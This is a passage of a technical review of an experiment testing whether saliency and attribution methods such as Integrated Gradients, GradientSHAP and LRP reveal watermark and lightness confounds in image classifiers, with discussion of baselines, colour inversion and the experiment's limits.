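Clark and colleagues compared the influence of the picture and the training set by calculating $R^2$, the share of the variance in RIW that each accounts for.

| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent | 45% | 64% | 63% | 67% | 54% |
| Confounded or balanced training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
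| Confounded or clean training | 26% | 7% | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| Balanced or clean training | 33% | 13% | 13% | 10% | 17% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods can barely distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one. The figures of 2% and 3% understate the difference in watermarked pictures because they combine pictures with and without the watermark, so the large effect of the watermark's presence counts as unexplained variation.

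The published means and standard errors allow a rough estimate of how often one RIW exceeds another, if the scores follow a bell curve. For watermarked cats, RIW is higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones in about 69% of random pairs of pictures with Integrated Gradients and 75% with LRP-αβ, where chance would be 50%. For the confounded networks, Integrated Gradients gives a watermarked cat a higher RIW than a clean one in over 99% of pairs.

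Training therefore has a small effect on the heatmaps. These scores are averages over five networks, and heatmaps from a single network probably overlap more. A user with only one network couldn't know whether 1.89 was high, because they would have no balanced network to compare it with.

The researchers report that all these differences are statistically significant ($p < 10^{-16}$). The tests treat the 1,440 test pictures of one data split as the sample, so they show that the differences would recur on new pictures but give less evidence about whether they would recur with newly trained networks.

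### Networks that had never seen a watermark

With every method, the watermark's RIW was highest for the networks trained on the clean set. This looks like the strongest evidence against attribution methods, because these networks could not have learned anything about the watermark.

But the watermark does affect these networks, since their AUROC falls from 89.8 on clean pictures to 87.1 on balanced ones. In the estimate from pairs, they rank a watermarked dog above a clean cat less often than a clean dog above a watermarked cat, so on average the watermark pushes their scores towards "cat". A method that gave the watermark no attribution would therefore describe these networks wrongly.

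Clark and colleagues don't use the accuracy loss in this way, though they accept that a feature's novelty can add to its attribution and that their results do not completely rule out the outlier hypothesis. The accuracy loss helps to explain why the clean-trained networks have a higher RIW than the balanced ones. It also counts against the claim that the heatmaps are largely independent of the model. The edge filter gives the same result for a picture whatever the network, but the RIW of LRP-αβ on the same watermarked cats is 1.77 for the balanced networks and 3.18 for the clean-trained ones.

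The accuracy loss cannot explain why the balanced networks' RIW is well above 1, because their accuracy does not depend on the watermark's presence. Perhaps these networks use some watermark pixels to correct others, as the model with the fur pixel and the background pixel did. Clark and colleagues consider this unlikely because suppression should have made RIW higher for the balanced networks than for the clean-trained ones. But this follows only if a clean-trained network responds little to the watermark. The watermark's novelty raises that network's RIW, so the comparison doesn't show whether suppression also raises the RIW of the balanced networks.

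### Effects that absolute values hide

RIW uses absolute scores, so it can miss a large difference in how much two networks rely on the watermark. Suppose one network's scores for the 1,983 watermark pixels scatter around zero with standard deviation $a$. Positive and negative scores mostly cancel, and their total is typically around $\sqrt{1983}\,a$, or $45a$, in magnitude. Suppose a second network has learned to associate the watermark with dogs, which adds $0.1a$ to every pixel's score. The expected total rises to $198a$, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the mean absolute score rises by only 0.5%.

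RIW would therefore be almost the same for both networks, even though the watermark as a whole matters far more to the second. Clark and colleagues do not report signed totals, so it is unclear how much of the similarity between their confounded and balanced networks is due to this effect.

For Integrated Gradients there is a baseline that would certainly reveal the difference. If the baseline is the same picture without the watermark, only the watermark pixels differ from it, and by completeness

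$$\sum_{i \in W} \phi_i = f(x^+) - f(x^-)$$

The signed total then equals the result of the test with paired pictures. This experiment therefore shows a failure of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and absolute scores, not of every use of the method.

This is little help to someone looking for an unknown confound, because they can't make the clean copy. A small shift in the same direction across hundreds of noisy pixels would also be hard to see in a heatmap. The argument limits what the experiment shows about the methods, but it supports Clark and colleagues' warning to people who inspect heatmaps by eye.

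### Inverted colours

Clark and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with an inverted encoding, in which 0 stands for white and 1 for black, to find out whether the watermark's brightness or its edges matter more. The inverted pictures contain the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. The edge filter's output also stays the same, because inversion only changes the sign of the filtered values, and the filter then takes their absolute value.

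The attribution methods no longer behaved alike:

- GradientSHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark area a lower RIW when the watermark was present, for all three sets of networks.
- Integrated Gradients did so for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible change for the clean-trained ones.
- Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave a higher RIW when the watermark was present. (The paper's discussion is less clear about LRP-αβ than its results section, and mentions the increase only for the clean-trained networks.)

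Clark and colleagues infer that attribution depends more on raw intensity than on edges. For the methods that multiply by the input, a simpler explanation is that a baseline of zero is black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one, so the nearly white watermark is far from the baseline only in the usual encoding.

Take a pixel with a value of 0.4 and a watermark with $m = 0.2$. The factor that multiplies the gradient changes as follows:

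| Encoding | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, baseline black | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Inverted, baseline white | 0.60 | 0.12 |

If the gradients have about the same size in both cases, the watermark more than doubles the pixel's attribution in the usual encoding and cuts it by four fifths in the inverted one. For Integrated Gradients, the equivalence is exact. Let $f$ be a network for the usual encoding and $\tilde f(z) = f(1 - z)$ the same network adapted to inverted pictures. At $z = 1 - x$, its attribution with a zero baseline is

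$$z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde f(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha = (x_i - 1) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\mathbf{1} + \alpha (x - \mathbf{1})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is an all-white picture. The right-hand side is Integrated Gradients for the original network with a white baseline. Inverting the colours while keeping the baseline at zero therefore changes the question from "why this picture and not a black one?" to "why this picture and not a white one?" With a black baseline in both encodings, the scores would be identical.

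Clark and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but the ideas behind it are older. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that a method that multiplies by the input can never highlight a pixel with the value 0. If black is 0, the method's heatmap for a black ball on a white background leaves the ball blank, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a similar change of encoding on handwritten digits. They shifted the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its output stayed the same. This changed the heatmaps of Gradient×Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, but not those of the plain gradient or of Integrated Gradients with a black picture as the baseline in both encodings.

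Kindermans and colleagues consider such a change a fault, because an explanation should not depend on something that doesn't affect the model. They made a chequered pattern appear in the heatmaps by adding it to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it. Their test has an advantage over the inverted watermarks because its two networks are known to compute the same function. Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the inverted pictures, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that these work in the same way as the originals.

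#### What the baseline doesn't explain

The baseline accounts for the direction of the reversal, but several results remain.

Pixel values alone do not explain the observed RIW. If the size of the gradients were unrelated to the pixel values, Integrated Gradients would have the same RIW as the raw picture, which is 1.40 for watermarked cats. Dividing the observed values by 1.40 gives 1.35 for the confounded networks, 1.23 for the balanced ones and 1.74 for the clean-trained ones. This division is crude, but it suggests that the gradients are also larger than average on the watermark, even for the balanced networks. Edges and suppression are both plausible reasons.

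The baseline also doesn't explain why the confounded and balanced networks have such similar scores, because multiplying by the pixel value would enlarge a difference in their gradients too.

LRP-αβ also depends on the input values, but it did not reverse. It distributes relevance proportionally and treats positive and negative contributions separately, so a patch of uniformly small values can still receive all the relevance of the units above it. This may be why values near zero matter less for LRP-αβ than for LRP-ε. Clark and colleagues do not test an explanation for the difference between the two variants.

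### Lightness as the confound

A watermark is a local feature. For the lightness experiment, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They represented each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue, then adjusted each picture's lightness values to follow one of three distributions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average lightness was 1/2 for normal pictures, 1/3 for darkened ones and 2/3 for brightened ones.

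In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. A classifier that used only this difference could get 75% of the pictures right, by classifying all the altered ones correctly and guessing half of the rest. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The third set contained only unaltered pictures.

Since the confound covers the whole picture, the researchers compared colour channels instead of regions. Their measure is the relative importance of lightness:

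$$\text{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i^{L}|}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \big(|\phi_i^{H}| + |\phi_i^{L}| + |\phi_i^{S}|\big)}$$

It is 1 if lightness gets the same attribution as the average channel, and 3 if it gets all of it.

Darkness and brightness are equally informative in the confounded set, so a method that tracked informativeness should give both a higher RIL than normal lightness. Instead, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and both versions of LRP gave brightened pictures a higher RIL and darkened pictures a lower one for all three sets of networks, including the set trained only on normal pictures.

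The zero baseline should again push results in this direction for methods that multiply by the input. If hue and saturation are both 0.3 and all three channels have gradients of the same size, RIL is 1.07 at a lightness of 1/3, 1.36 at 1/2 and 1.58 at 2/3, whatever the network has learned about lightness. Clark and colleagues did not try a baseline of medium lightness, which would change the prediction because darkened and brightened pictures are both further from it on average than normal ones.

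Deconvolution was the exception. It gave no noticeable difference in RIL between dark, normal and bright pictures for the balanced and normal networks. For the confounded networks, it gave dark and bright pictures a slightly higher RIL than normal ones, as the informativeness hypothesis predicts. It is also the only one of the five methods that neither uses a baseline nor divides relevance according to input values. But it marked the watermark for every set of networks, so its success with lightness doesn't make it a reliable detector of confounds.

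The training set also affected the other methods somewhat. The gap in RIL between dark and bright pictures was wider for the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ. A user with only one network would find this gap hard to use, for the same reason as with RIW.

### Is salience the cause?

The worry that heatmaps reflect the picture more than the network predates this experiment. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes two standard tests for this problem. One compares the heatmaps of a trained network with those of a network with random weights. The other compares the heatmaps of networks trained on true labels and on shuffled ones. A method fails either test if the heatmaps look alike. The paper also shows Gradient×Input heatmaps for a handwritten 3, in which the 3 is clearly visible whichever digit's score the method is explaining.

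*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which introduced these tests, found that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge filter, and warned that visual inspection is not enough to tell them apart. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that randomising the weights greatly changed the heatmaps of Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The outline of a bird remained visible with Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, and the Guided Backprop heatmap hardly changed.

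Clark and colleagues' comparison is closer to what a user needs, because all the networks work well and differ only in what they learned about the watermark from their training pictures. A method could easily distinguish a trained network from a random one and still give confounded and balanced networks similar heatmaps.

Their experiment strongly supports the conclusion that, with default settings and absolute scores, a high attribution on a bright watermark is poor evidence that a network like theirs uses it as a shortcut. Their explanation, salience, is less secure. Salience depends on how the picture looks, which inverting the encoding doesn't change, so a method driven by salience should give the watermark the same attribution in both encodings. Deconvolution and perhaps LRP-αβ are consistent with this, but GradientSHAP and LRP-ε are not, and Integrated Gradients mostly is not. For these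 three, distance from the baseline better describes what changed.

A more direct test would vary edge sharpness and distance from the baseline separately. With a black baseline, it could compare a dark, sharp-edged watermark that stands out on a light background but is close to the baseline with a bright, blurred patch that is far from the baseline but has few edges for a filter to detect. Clark and colleagues used one light watermark throughout. They suggest that future studies vary salience in steps and that benchmarks include planted features that blend into the background.

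### Limits of the experiment

The 150 watermark networks for the two fixed-position encodings and the networks for the random position all share one small architecture. Clark and colleagues chose a standard design to make their results comparable with earlier work. They argue that better results for some other network would not help users much without a theory of when to expect them. Their argument is reasonable as advice, but it leaves open whether large pretrained networks show the same pattern.

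One reason these results may not generalise is that LRP-αβ behaved differently on the horse photographs, where it did not mark the tag for a deep network that ignored it. Clark and colleagues used the same settings, but their heatmaps marked the watermark regardless of how the networks were trained. The two studies differ in the size of the mark, the network and the preparation of the pictures, and any of these could explain the different results. The new results do not undermine the original finding about the horse classifier, because that finding was based on edited photographs as well as heatmaps.

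The researchers used each method's default settings. They point out that tuning requires knowing in advance which parts of a picture matter, and that a method tuned to highlight known features may miss unknown ones. But changing the baseline does not require such knowledge. Using an average or mid-grey picture, which any user can do, would have tested how far the results depend on the black baseline.

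They also did not measure how much attribution the animals received. RIW compares the watermark with the whole picture, so a dog's face could score even higher than a watermark with an RIW of 2. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that anyone inspecting the heatmaps would still consider such a watermark relevant.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) gives a more favourable account of heatmaps. It adds up attributions within meaningful segments of many pictures and reports that the resulting tables reveal shortcuts, even when few pictures contain the shortcut or it hardly affects accuracy. This is consistent with the results of Clark and colleagues, whose methods also marked the watermark when the network relied on it. A harder requirement is that the same segment score much lower for a network that was trained on it equally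 often but learned no link between it and the label.

The watermark and lightness experiments included no perturbation-based methods, so they do not show whether LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion would have done better. Removing the whole watermark would probably separate the confounded networks from the balanced ones, because it repeats the paired test. Smaller patches might not, because a patch that covers half of the watermark leaves the other half visible. If a balanced network uses one part of the watermark to correct another, its output could then change sharply, as the two-pixel model's output did when only its background pixel changed.
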